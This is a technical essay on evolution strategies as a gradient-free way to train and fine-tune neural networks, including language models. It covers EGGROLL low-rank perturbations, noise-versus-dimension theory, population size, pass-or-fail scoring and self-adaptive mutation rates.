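When σ is tiny, J and F have almost the same slope, and an evolution strategy is a noisy way of measuring the ordinary gradient. With a larger σ, the slopes can differ greatly. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) show this on invented fitness landscapes with two weights, where they could watch the search move.

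One landscape is a hill with a small hole of zero fitness at its peak. An exact gradient method climbs to the edge of the hole and stops. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy settles in the middle of the hole because most of the perturbed networks land on the high ground around it. Their average fitness is high, but the network at the centre, which is the one a user would run, scores zero. With σ = 0.002, the strategy stops at the edge, like the gradient method.

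In a second landscape, fitness rises along a path that gets steadily narrower. The gradient method follows it to the end. The evolution strategy with σ = 0.12 stops partway, because further along too many of its perturbed networks would fall off the sides. A third landscape has a flat gap of zero fitness with higher ground beyond it. With σ = 0.18, some perturbed networks land on the far side and the centre moves across, while with a smaller σ it stays stuck. If fitness stays at zero beyond the drop, the strategy with the large σ stays where it is. A gradient method with enough momentum, which keeps it moving in the direction of its earlier steps, also crosses the gap, but it goes over the drop even when there is no higher ground beyond.

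Lehman and colleagues then trained networks on the humanoid task using an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. They added random noise to the weights of networks with similar scores. The networks from the evolution strategy kept much more of their performance than those from the other two methods. The genetic algorithm used the same kind of random mutation, so mutation alone does not produce this tolerance. But its mutations had a narrower spread, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

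*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* proves that the method reduces to comparing fitness values at nearby points. This is consistent with the claim that evolution strategies favour weights that tolerate perturbation. The comparisons in the proof use perturbations of the same size σ, so they average over the same neighbourhood and favour such weights for the same reason.

Tolerance is useful in a system that will keep changing its weights, because small further changes are less likely to break it. But it rules out solutions that require precise weights, as in the narrowing path. It also depends on the network having no control over σ. Lehman and colleagues warn that if evolution can also adjust the size of its own mutations, a candidate can become perfectly tolerant by making its mutations negligible, and then it stops changing. Salimans and colleagues prevented a similar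 problem by steadily shrinking the network's weights during training, since a fixed σ disturbs a network less as its weights grow.

### Billions of weights with a population of 30

For some years after 2017, researchers applied evolution strategies only to networks with at most a few million weights. They generally assumed that random search over all the weights of a language model would need far too many tests. When Qiu and colleagues tried it in 2025, they used a very simple version of the method, without paired perturbations, rank-based scores or adaptive step sizes.

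In each generation, the program draws 30 random seeds. For each seed, it generates noise and adds it to the model's weights one layer at a time, has the model answer a set of questions, and records the average reward. It then regenerates the same noise and subtracts it, which restores the original weights without keeping a second copy of the model in memory. After all 30 tests, it normalises the scores and adds each perturbation to the weights in proportion to its score. The program runs no backward pass, so it needs little more memory than running the model does.

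They compared this with GRPO and with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that GRPO simplifies. All the methods evaluated the same total number of Countdown questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The GRPO results use groups of 30 answers.

| Model | Before | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
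| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy performed best on all seven models, with an average gain of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO. In most cases it matched the reinforcement learning methods with less than a fifth of the question evaluations. Salimans and colleagues had found the opposite on their harder robot tasks. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for all their evolutionary runs but searched a small grid of settings for each reinforcement learning run, so the comparison did not obviously favour evolution.

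Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies explore differently, and the difference is visible in the smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that a model already produces occasionally, and this model solved one problem in a thousand. Evolution strategies perturb the weights to produce slightly different models, some of which may be better at the task than the original ever is.

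Still, Countdown is a single narrow puzzle, and a 28-point lead on one model depends as much on how GRPO performed in this set-up as on how evolution did. Two comparisons published in 2026 found the methods much closer together. The evolution strategy scored slightly below GRPO in one and matched or beat it in the other.

The small population, only 30, is the more surprising result. Qiu and colleagues say that earlier researchers, including Salimans and colleagues, needed 10,000 or more, but *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) puts the largest population in Salimans and colleagues' 2017 experiments at 1,440. Thirty is far below either figure, and it may be enough because only a few directions in a language model's weight space matter for the task.

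*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* used the same algorithm. Each perturbed model answered a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, said whether it knew the answer. It earned two points for a right answer with a "yes", none for a wrong answer with a "yes", and one point for any "no". For a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights, the share of "yes" replies paired with a wrong answer fell from 54% to 30%, and trivia accuracy rose from 36% to 51%.

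### Low-rank perturbations

Large populations are slow to evaluate on modern hardware mainly because of the time spent reading weights from memory. A graphics processor such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, so it works efficiently only if it reads a layer's weights once and applies them to hundreds of inputs. When every input goes through a differently perturbed network, the processor has to read a new set of weights for each one. It then performs less than one operation per byte and spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem by running each perturbed model on hundreds of questions, which limited how many different perturbations they could test.

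Sarkar and colleagues changed the perturbations themselves. A layer's weights form a grid, or matrix, W with m rows and n columns. An ordinary perturbation draws a separate random number for each entry. Their method, EGGROLL, draws one list of m numbers, a, and one list of n numbers, b, and multiplies them together to fill the grid. For example, a = (1, −2) and b = (0.5, 1) give

```
 0.5    1
−1     −2
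```

Each row is a multiple of b, which is what it means for a matrix to have rank one. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the method needs 8,192 random numbers instead of about 16.8 million. It also never has to build the perturbed matrix, because for an input x

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x)

The first term multiplies by the same W for the whole population, so the processor reads W once and applies it to every member. The second term differs for each member, but it only requires computing one sum of products, b·x, and multiplying the list a by the result.

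Sarkar and colleagues measured speeds up to 91% of that of running the unperturbed model, and more than a hundred times that of ordinary perturbations at large population sizes. They timed a single linear layer of width 8,192, using random numbers generated in advance, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to the speed of a full training run.

Each perturbation is a rank-one grid, but the update adds up many of them with different patterns, and with enough of them it can change a layer in any way. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions and with a small enough σ, the average rank-one update approaches that of an ordinary evolution strategy as the number of weights grows.

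Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, examined the effects of the rank-one restriction at realistic sizes. For a layer 4,096 wide, rank-one perturbations increase the variance of the estimate by only 0.098%. In theory they can also shift the average direction of the update. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a fitness function on which the rank-one method moves away from an optimum, while the rank-two method moves towards it. They found little sign of this problem in practice. In small blocks of a language model with 0.6 billion weights, the average of 8,192 rank-one directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation (1 would mean exactly the same direction). Rank eight gave no reliable improvement over rank one and took 12–25% longer per update.

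The size of the perturbations, σ, mattered much more. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.004 reduced the average reward by 70–100% in tests on models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, so someone outside the network still has to choose σ well.

### A language model trained without gradients

Because the perturbations took little computation, Sarkar and colleagues could try training a language model from random weights by evolution alone, which is harder than fine-tuning. They designed a model that would be awkward to train by backpropagation. Its weights are integers from −127 to 127, and all its calculations use integers. It has no separate nonlinear functions. When a sum falls outside the permitted range, the hardware clips it to the limit, which supplies the nonlinearity that a network needs. The model is a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time and carries forward a summary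 of what it has read. It has six layers, a width of 256 and about 4.9 million weights.

To update the weights, the program records only which of the two perturbations in each opposite pair predicted the next characters better. It adds up these results for each weight and moves the weight up or down by one if the total passes a threshold.

With a population of 1,048,576 and 16 sequences of text per step, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for the backpropagation baseline. The loss is the average number of bits the model would need to encode each character of unseen text, so lower is better. The baseline was a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with the same number of layers and width. It used ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, and Sarkar and colleagues trained it by stochastic gradient descent on the same amount of text per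 step.

This shows that evolution can train a language model from scratch, but it is poor evidence that evolution does so better than backpropagation. The two models have different architectures, so any difference in their results may not come from the training method. Plain stochastic gradient descent is also a weak choice for transformers, which developers usually train with adaptive methods such as Adam. The largest evolutionary run used about 180 times as many processor hours as the baseline. Sarkar and colleagues present the method as a way to use extra computation to get better results when data are scarce. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

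The model did much worse on the same data when each step used only two perturbed networks instead of a large population. Larger populations also needed more text to be useful. With only four sequences per step, a population of about a million did no better than one of 262,144. By contrast, 30 perturbations were enough for fine-tuning in the Countdown experiment, where pretraining by gradient descent had already taught the models most of what they needed.

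In fine-tuning, EGGROLL roughly matched reinforcement learning. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 28.0% to 41.4%, the same average that a published reinforcement learning run reached with matching settings. Among the larger sets, EGGROLL did better on MATH-500, a collection of 500 competition-style problems (75.8% against 67.4%), and worse on MinervaMath (31.3% against 40.1%).

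EGGROLL did better than GRPO on RWKV-7, a family of recurrent language models. After equal time on one processor, a version with 1.5 billion weights solved 35% of Countdown problems when trained with EGGROLL and 23% when trained with GRPO. Recurrent models use little memory per answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could fit only 64. This advantage comes from the hardware and the choice of model, and it would be smaller for a transformer. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a version with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 processors, which raised its score on a 2025 American mathematics competition from 7% to 33%. They had no GRPO result for comparison because GRPO needed too much memory at that size.

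### One test per direction

EGGROLL tests every perturbation with both signs. Kaya and Hashemi propose a variant, LOO-ROLL, that tests it with only one. In place of the opposite perturbation, it compares each score with the average score of the rest of the population (LOO stands for "leave one out"):

g = (1/Nσ) Σ (Fᵢ − average of the other scores) εᵢ

The expected update stays the same as EGGROLL's when each network's baseline excludes its own score. The calculation involves little more than subtracting the population's mean score, which Qiu and colleagues had already done with ordinary perturbations.

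If fitness changes linearly over the range of the perturbations, using the saved tests to try new directions should roughly halve the squared error of the estimate. Kaya and Hashemi measured reductions of 49–50% in blocks of a real language model. They then fine-tuned complete models with up to 14 billion weights, running each setting five times. The table gives LOO-ROLL's advantage over EGGROLL in percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH-500.

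| Model | GSM8K, equal tests | GSM8K, equal time | MATH-500, equal tests | MATH-500, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.3 | +2.9 | −0.1 | +12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.1 | +14.1 | +0.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.1 | +7.9 | +0.6 | +8.1 |

In the "equal tests" runs, LOO-ROLL tried twice as many directions per update and made the same number of updates as EGGROLL. Each update was about twice as accurate, yet the final models were hardly any better. In the "equal time" runs, it kept the number of directions the same and used the time it saved to make more updates. On MATH-500 with the largest model, it made about 523 updates in 29 hours, compared with EGGROLL's 200, and accuracy rose from 44.7% to 52.8%. On Countdown, even the equal-time runs changed the results by less than two points.

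The gains therefore came from taking more steps rather than better-aimed ones. That leaves open whether EGGROLL could have caught up by taking longer steps. Kaya and Hashemi used the learning rate from their EGGROLL runs for both methods and did not tune it separately for LOO-ROLL. The large gains from extra updates suggest that the EGGROLL runs stopped while they were still improving. If so, a higher learning rate might have closed part of the gap without extra computation.

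## Why the cost grows with the number of weights

In a space of billions of weights, any practical number of tests gives an update that is almost entirely noise. By the classical account of search by scores, such updates should fail, yet they worked for Kaya and Hashemi's models, and making them twice as accurate hardly improved the results. How much the noise slows the search depends on how the score varies with the weights near the starting network, and pretraining seems to change this.

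### One number per test

Testing a perturbed network with d weights gives one number. A backward pass takes about as much computation and gives the whole gradient, which has one number for each weight. Measuring that gradient with tests alone would mean changing the weights one at a time, which takes at least d tests. An evolution strategy instead estimates the gradient from N random directions, and the error of this estimate has an exact formula.

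Suppose the score is a straight slope over the range of the perturbations, with gradient g. Testing a perturbation ε with both signs then gives the slope along ε exactly. That slope is g·ε (multiply matching entries and add up), and the estimate from this one direction is (g·ε)ε. Over many draws it averages g. Its squared length is (g·ε)²|ε|². The first factor averages |g|² and the second averages d, and because the two are slightly correlated, their product averages (d + 2)|g|². Subtracting |g|² for the correct part leaves a squared error of (d + 1)|g|², and averaging N independent directions divides this by N:

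average squared error = ((d + 1)/N) · |g|²

Kaya and Hashemi prove a general version that also covers low-rank perturbations. In the small example with two adjustable weights and two pairs of tests, the formula gives an average squared error of 1.5 times the squared gradient. The estimate in that example had a squared error of only 0.18 times the squared gradient, so the draw was lucky.

With d = 7 billion and N = 30, the squared error is about 233 million times the squared gradient, and the square root of 233 million is about 15,000. So for every unit the update moves the model in the direction of steepest improvement, it moves the model about 15,000 units in directions unrelated to the slope.

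Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, give the same ratio for a model of this size. They also calculated it, from an almost identical formula. What researchers have measured is the total distance that the weights travel. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with four billion weights, using N = 30 and a learning rate α of 0.00075. If nearly all the movement is noise, the weights should follow a random walk, and after T updates their distance from the start should be

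α√(dT/N)

After 100 updates on Countdown, the formula gives a distance of 87, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. After 400 updates spread over four tasks, the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.00.

On Countdown, GRPO moved the same model's weights by 1.00 and reached almost the same accuracy as the evolution strategy (74.5% against 75.1%). At the four checkpoints, the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. This is well below the ratio of 15,000, partly because useful movements point in roughly the same direction from one update to the next and add up, while random ones partly cancel. Some of GRPO's movement is also unnecessary for the task, so the two ratios measure slightly different things.

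### What the lower bounds assume

A cleverer way of combining the scores would not remove the dependence on d. Several theorems set a minimum number of tests for any method that sees only scores. They concern convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys, and they count how many tests a method needs to get within a distance a of the lowest value. Leaving out constants, the main results are these:

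| Function and type of test | Scores needed | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, limited slope, two tests on the same random data | d/a² | 1/a² |
| Convex, limited slope, new random data for every test | d²/a² | 1/a² |
| Strongly convex, new noise in every test | at least d/a² | 1/a |
| Convex and smooth, accelerated methods | d/√a | 1/√a |

The top two rows come from *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013). Testing two candidates on the same data saves a factor of d because the random variation from sampling the data cancels, as it does in EGGROLL's opposite pairs.

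Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) proved the third in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*. Their functions curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, which makes the problem easy for gradient methods. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many noisy gradients, but a hundred times as many noisy scores. Without noise, they note, the gap is only a low power of d. They also found that as the number of tests grows, a method that learns only which of two candidates is better can reduce its error at the same rate as one that sees the scores. Evolutionary methods that ignore the size of a difference may therefore lose less than one would expect.

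The last row is from the survey *Randomized gradient-free methods in convex optimization* (2022). In 2017, Yurii Nesterov and Vladimir Spokoiny likewise found that random-direction search is slower than gradient methods by a factor of about d for convex functions. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that methods that use no randomness do worse, needing a number of tests that grows almost with the square of d, even if every score is exact. That result doesn't cover evolution strategies, which pick their directions at random.

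All the lower bounds describe the hardest function in a class. Jamieson and colleagues built theirs from bowl-shaped functions that curve equally in every direction, each with its lowest point at one of at least 2^(d/8) corners of a d-dimensional cube. To find the right corner, a search has to work out whether to raise or lower each of a large share of the weights. If fine-tuning a language model were like this, a population of 30 would be far too small.

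### The slowdown when most directions are flat

Suppose instead that the score curves equally along r directions, that the gradient lies within them, and that the score is flat in all the others. In the notation of this section, a step Δ away from the current weights θ changes the score to

F(θ + Δ) = F(θ) + g·Δ − (λ/2)|Δᵣ|²

where λ is the curvature and Δᵣ is the part of the step that lies in the r curved directions.

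The gain from an exact gradient step, Δ = αg, is α|g|² from the slope minus (λ/2)α²|g|² from the curvature. It is largest when the learning rate α is 1/λ, where it equals |g|²/(2λ).

An evolution strategy replaces g with its estimate. The average gain from the slope is still α|g|², because the errors average out. The loss depends on the squared length of the estimate, but only on the part in the curved directions, where the method behaves like an evolution strategy on a network with r weights. The error formula, with r in place of d, gives that part an average squared length of |g|²(1 + (r + 1)/N). The average change in score is therefore

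α|g|² − (λ/2)α²|g|²·S, where S = 1 + (r + 1)/N

The best learning rate is now 1/(λS), and the gain is |g|²/(2λS). An evolutionary step makes 1/S as much progress as a gradient step, and the total number of weights no longer appears in either formula.

With N = 30 and r = 100, S is about 4.4. With r = d = 7 billion, it is about 233 million. The update contains 15,000 parts noise to one part signal in both cases, but if r is 100, nearly all of the noise falls in directions where it leaves the score alone. (A direction that is flat for one score need not be flat for the model's other abilities.)

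The formula also shows how population size affects the total number of tests. Each step takes 2N tests, so matching one gradient step takes a total of 2N × S = 2(N + r + 1). For r = 100, that is 262 tests with N = 30 and 204 with N = 1. As long as N is well below r, a larger population mostly replaces many small steps with fewer large ones and has little effect on the total. Cho and Han (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* for scores that vary continuously with the weights. If the learning rate grows in proportion to N, the expected movement and its spread depend only on the total number of tests.

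In practice, curvature varies across directions instead of being either λ or zero. A more general measure of effective dimension is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one, which equals r in the simple case above. It can be large even if almost every direction looks flat. Seven billion directions, each with a ten-millionth of the largest curvature, would add 700 to it.

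### Evidence that r is small in pretrained models

That measure comes from Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*. Their method, MeZO, used a single pair of opposite perturbations per step to fine-tune language models with up to 66 billion weights. On a 13-billion-weight model, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 language tasks.

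They proved that the slowdown depends on the effective dimension instead of d, provided the effective dimension is small near the current weights. Measuring it for a large model takes too much computation, so they relied on earlier studies of other networks. Two of their own observations support the assumption. First, freezing most of the model and tuning a small set of added weights did not make the method noticeably faster, although it should have if the speed depended on the number of weights. Second, the method worked only when a prompt phrased each task as text to complete, which makes fine-tuning resemble pretraining.

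Other researchers had approached the question by restricting training to a small number of directions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that training in a small space of new coordinates could be as effective as training all the weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, cite a more extreme case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to only 13 parameters. These results show that a good solution exists within a few directions, but they don't show that the score is flat in the billions of others, which the slowdown formula requires.

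Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested the effect of model size more directly. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights and three sets of questions, on school mathematics, science and common sense. For each combination of model and question set, they scored 240 random perturbations of the weights and calculated how much the best of N perturbations would improve on the original model. The improvement rose quickly with N and levelled off at around 30 to 40, regardless of model size. At every size, the best of 30 improved on the original if the perturbations were small enough.

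The levelling-off is weak evidence by itself because, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, the best of N random draws generally shows diminishing returns as N grows. The existence of good perturbations doesn't prove much either, since on a straight slope half of all random perturbations improve the score whatever d is. But if the total curvature had grown in proportion to the number of weights, nearly all the perturbed models would eventually have scored below the original, and at the smaller perturbation scales this did not happen. Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvature itself, so their conclusion that few directions matter is an inference.

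They draw the same inference from how training runs end. With fixed settings, the score on the training problems often rises, peaks and then declines, under both evolution and GRPO. They reproduced this pattern in a model with 128 weights by making 16 directions strongly curved and the other 112 one-twentieth as curved. The search quickly uses up the gains in the steep directions, while random movement in the shallow ones builds up and slowly lowers the score. A small population therefore still has some drawback, even in fine-tuning. A larger population late in the run, smaller perturbations, or stopping at the peak would limit the damage.

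Hoy and colleagues found further support for this when they mixed the weights of two models they had trained, one by evolution and one with GRPO. Accuracy did not drop sharply at any mixing proportion. The evolved model was about 90 times further from the starting weights than the GRPO model, so much of the distance it had moved made no difference to these tasks.

### Progress when every perturbed model is worse

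Liang and colleagues attribute the success of small populations to the many good candidates close to the current model. Dailey and colleagues found that an evolution strategy can improve a model even when none of the candidates beats it. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with N = 30 and σ = 0.001, and counted how many of the perturbed models beat the central one in each generation. A fair share did early in training. Later, none did, but the central model kept improving.

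In a space with billions of dimensions, random perturbations all have almost the same length. Curvature therefore lowers the scores of all 30 models by a similar amount, and the slope still separates the better directions from the worse ones. The central network then moves a much shorter distance than the perturbations, and averaging cancels much of their noise, so the network improves by following the slope and avoids most of the loss from curvature.

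When σ was a tenth or a quarter of its usual value, more of the perturbed models beat the central one, but learning was slower. A model's accuracy jumps when an answer flips between right and wrong, and with small perturbations these jumps hide the slope. Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average.

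Their analysis gives a rough lower bound on r. With r equally curved directions, curvature puts the average perturbed model √(r/2) standard deviations below the central one, if nothing else contributes to the spread of the scores. For r = 100 that is about seven standard deviations, so a perturbed model that beats the central one would be very rare. Other sources of spread would shrink the gap, so a gap of five standard deviations implies an r of at least 50. By the end of the Sudoku run the gap was several standard deviations, which suggests that r was not tiny. The gap doesn't set an upper limit on r, because r could be much larger if noise in the scores had shrunk the gap.

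They also measured how much one update improved the model at different population sizes, and found that the gain stopped growing at around N = 30. Their learning rate was fixed, so a larger population could only reduce how much of the gain was lost to curvature, and at N = 30 there was little left to reduce.

### Training from scratch

Pretraining reduces the number of directions that matter, and a network with random weights has had none. This probably explains much of the difference between the 30 perturbations that Qiu and colleagues used and the population of about a million that EGGROLL used to train a small language model from scratch. If all 4.9 million weights of that model had mattered equally, half a million opposite pairs would have reduced S to about ten. By the same formula, matching one gradient step would have taken about 11 million tests. The true r was presumably lower, but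 nobody has reported it.

Training from scratch can work with a small population. Dailey and colleagues used a population of N = 16 to train an image-recognition network, starting from 60,000 random weights, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The task is easy and the network was tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about language models. It is still consistent with the formula, in which a small population reduces the progress made at each step but does not prevent it.

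### Pass-or-fail scores

So far the argument has assumed that each test reveals at least a noisy slope. If a program marks answers only as right or wrong, two perturbed models can get exactly the same number right, and the comparison then reveals nothing. Cho and Han estimate the probability of such a tie as

q ≈ 1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − c))

B is the number of questions in the test, p is the model's accuracy, and c is the correlation between the two models' successes on individual questions. The chance that all N pairs tie is qᴺ.

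For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights answering 16 school mathematics questions, p was 0.466 and c was 0.424, which gives q = 0.19. Cho and Han tested 200 pairs and found ties in 19% of them. Across 12 combinations of model and test length, two to five pairs were enough for a 95% chance that at least one pair would not tie.

Ties were therefore rare enough that even N = 2 should usually have given a usable signal. Yet training with two pairs collapsed in all six combinations of model and task that Cho and Han tried, mainly because the scores were normalised. Subtracting the mean from two numbers and dividing by their standard deviation always gives +1 and −1, however small the difference between them. A lucky answer to one question then moves the model as far as a large, consistent improvement would. Without normalisation, none of the six runs collapsed and five improved. Qiu and colleagues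 also normalised their scores, so some of the apparent need for 30 perturbations may come from this step. Cho and Han did not test that set-up, however.

Ties become a serious problem when a model almost never succeeds. The smallest model in the Countdown experiments initially solved one problem in a thousand. If two perturbed copies each had that chance of solving each problem, independently, they would tie on about 97% of tests with 16 problems. All 30 pairs would tie in nearly four generations out of ten. With 200 problems per test, a generation in which every pair tied would be very rare, but each test would take more than 12 times the work. Even when a pair doesn't tie, a difference that comes from one lucky answer is weak evidence of which direction is better.

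A continuous score avoids ties. The probability that the model assigns to the correct answer is one such score, but using it requires knowing the correct answer and having access to the model's internal probabilities. Malladi and colleagues compared accuracy with a continuous score on a smaller language model. Accuracy worked nearly as well for judging whether film reviews were positive (92.7% against 93.3%), but much worse for sorting questions by type (68.6% against 94.3%).

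### Tests, computation, memory and time

The factor of d in the classical bounds compares methods that use only scores with methods that use gradients of the objective itself. Those gradients are available in pretraining but not in reinforcement learning. GRPO uses backpropagation to compute how the weights affect the probability of each answer, but it still has to estimate the gradient of the average reward from a sample of scored answers. The gradient method that evolution is compared with is therefore much weaker in reinforcement learning, which helps explain how evolution could need fewer question evaluations than GRPO on Countdown and yet be so inefficient at pretraining.

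Even against ordinary gradient descent, the number of steps is only one of the costs. Backpropagation has to keep the intermediate results of every layer until the backward pass reaches them, along with the gradient and usually a running record of past gradients. MeZO stores none of this. For the OPT family of language models, Malladi and colleagues' figures compare as follows:

| Resource | MeZO compared with fine-tuning by backpropagation |
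|---|---|
| Steps | 32 times as many (20,000 against 625) |
| Memory, 13 billion weights | One-twelfth |
| Processors, 30 billion weights | One-eighth |
| Time per step, 30 billion weights | 7.74 times shorter |
| Total processor hours, 30 billion weights | About half |

MeZO took 32 times as many steps, but each step was 7.74 times faster, so the whole run took roughly four times as long. It used an eighth of the hardware, and therefore fewer processor hours. Malladi and colleagues caution that this saving depends on their implementation, and they left out several techniques that make backpropagation faster or reduce its memory use.

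Extra processors can reduce the elapsed time, as they did for Salimans and colleagues' walking robot, but the slowdown S never falls below 1. With r = 100, raising N from 30 to 100 reduces S from 4.4 to 2.0, and raising N to 1,000 reduces S only to 1.1. Adding more processors after that barely reduces the number of steps, so evolution can finish sooner than gradient descent only if each of its steps takes less time. When r is in the millions, extra processors keep helping up to much larger values of N, but the total computation is correspondingly large.

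## Networks that generate their own mutations or weight updates

Most random mutations are useless or harmful, and they are generated without regard to the network they change. Lehman and colleagues' safe mutations scaled each change according to its likely effect, but used a fixed formula outside the network. Other researchers have tried to make the network generate its own changes. If a network's own weights shape its mutations, selection can act on how it mutates as well as on how it performs. The simplest designs give each network one extra number that controls the size of its mutations, while the most thorough let a network rewrite all its weights as it runs.

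### Inherited mutation rates

In a self-adaptive genetic algorithm, each candidate carries its own mutation scale σ alongside its weights θ. A child receives a slightly altered copy of its parent's σ, and the program uses the new value to mutate the child's weights:

```
σ′ = σ · exp(τz)
θ′ = θ + σ′ε
```

Here z is one draw from the standard normal distribution, ε is a list of d such draws, and τ is a fixed number that sets how quickly σ can change. With τ = 0.2, a draw of z = 1 raises σ by 22%, and a draw of z = −1 lowers it by 18%. The exponential keeps σ positive and makes doubling as likely as halving. Selection acts on σ indirectly, because a value spreads if the networks that carry it do well. In principle, selection could therefore favour large mutations early in a run and small ones later.

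Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, tested whether selection finds good mutation rates. They studied self-copying computer programs in a simulated world called Avida, rather than neural networks. Each program had 100 instructions and ran and reproduced faster if it could perform certain logical operations. They first ran populations of 3,600 programs for about 15,000 generations at each of 15 fixed mutation rates. The best rate in the long run was about 4.64 mutations per offspring.

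They then let the rate vary by the rule above, which changed it in half of all offspring, typically by about 7%. The table gives the average final fitness in powers of ten, relative to the original program.

| Mutation rate (mutations per offspring) | Final fitness, as a power of ten |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.64 | 14.45 |
| Inherited, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Inherited, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

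In populations that started with a mutation rate of 10, the rate fell below the best value and kept falling. In those that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a while but stayed more than a hundred times below the best value. Clune and colleagues changed the ancestor, the environment and the rule for altering the rate, but the rates still settled too low.

A high mutation rate harms a lineage in every generation, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, while the rare improvement may come much later or not at all. At 4.64 mutations per offspring, only about one offspring in a hundred is an exact copy of its parent. Clune and colleagues set programs with this rate against otherwise identical programs that could not mutate. The programs that could not mutate drove the others extinct in all 50 runs, each time in fewer than 40 generations, although they could never improve again.

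How badly selection sets mutation rates depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. In a simplified landscape with two peaks, Clune and colleagues varied the width of the low-fitness valley between the peaks. With no valley or a narrow one, the inherited mutation rates settled near the best value, and the populations did slightly better than with the best fixed rate. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose, but the inherited rates fell. Crossing a wide valley takes several mutations at once, so a successful crossing may take a long time to occur, and lineages with low mutation rates can take over in the meantime. Their spread makes a crossing even less likely.

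The problem largely disappeared when a lineage did not have to wait for one of its members to cross the valley. In one set of 250 contests, a lineage with the best rate took over the population 149 times against a lineage with a quarter of that rate. When one of its members started on the far side of the valley, it took over 242 times.

*Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Miikkulainen and Liu, 2022) reports the same pattern in genetic algorithms that minimise standard test functions. Inherited mutation rates worked well on smooth functions but shrank too far on rugged ones. The paper's alternative, GESMR, keeps the rates in a separate population. Each rate mutates a group of candidates and is judged by the best change in the group instead of the average. A high rate can therefore survive even if it ruins nearly every candidate, as long as it occasionally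 produces a large gain. GESMR worked better than inherited rates on most problems, but its candidates no longer carry their own mutation rates, and it needs an additional selection rule outside the candidates to choose them.

*Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) contains a proof that inherited mutation rates can succeed where simpler schemes fail. The proof uses a constructed problem in which one region requires a high rate and another a low one. A population with a fixed low rate gets stuck on a peak, while a fixed high rate or a random mixture of the two rates can take exponentially long to find the solution.

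### Networks that copy their own weights

When a network inherits its mutation rate, an outside program still copies the network. A quine is a program that prints its own source code. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) built a neural network that outputs its own weights.

The main obstacle is size, because a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights, far more than it can output at once. Chang and Lipson's network therefore takes a position in its list of weights as input and outputs only the weight at that position, so copying all 20,100 weights takes 20,100 runs. A fixed layer of random numbers turns the position into signals for the rest of the network, and the network doesn't have to copy that layer.

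Training reduces the copying error

L = Σ ( f(c) − θ_c )²

where f(c) is the network's output for position c and θ_c is the weight actually there. The target moves during training, because each update changes the weights that the network is supposed to predict. Gradient-based training alone reduced the error from 90.16 to 32.10. Chang and Lipson did much better when they repeatedly replaced the weights with the network's own predictions and trained again after each replacement. After ten rounds the error was 0.86, or about 0.0065 per weight on average.

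They also tried an evolutionary method with a population of one, which made a random change and kept it if the error fell. It took about 5,000 passes through the weights to match what plain gradient descent achieved in ten.

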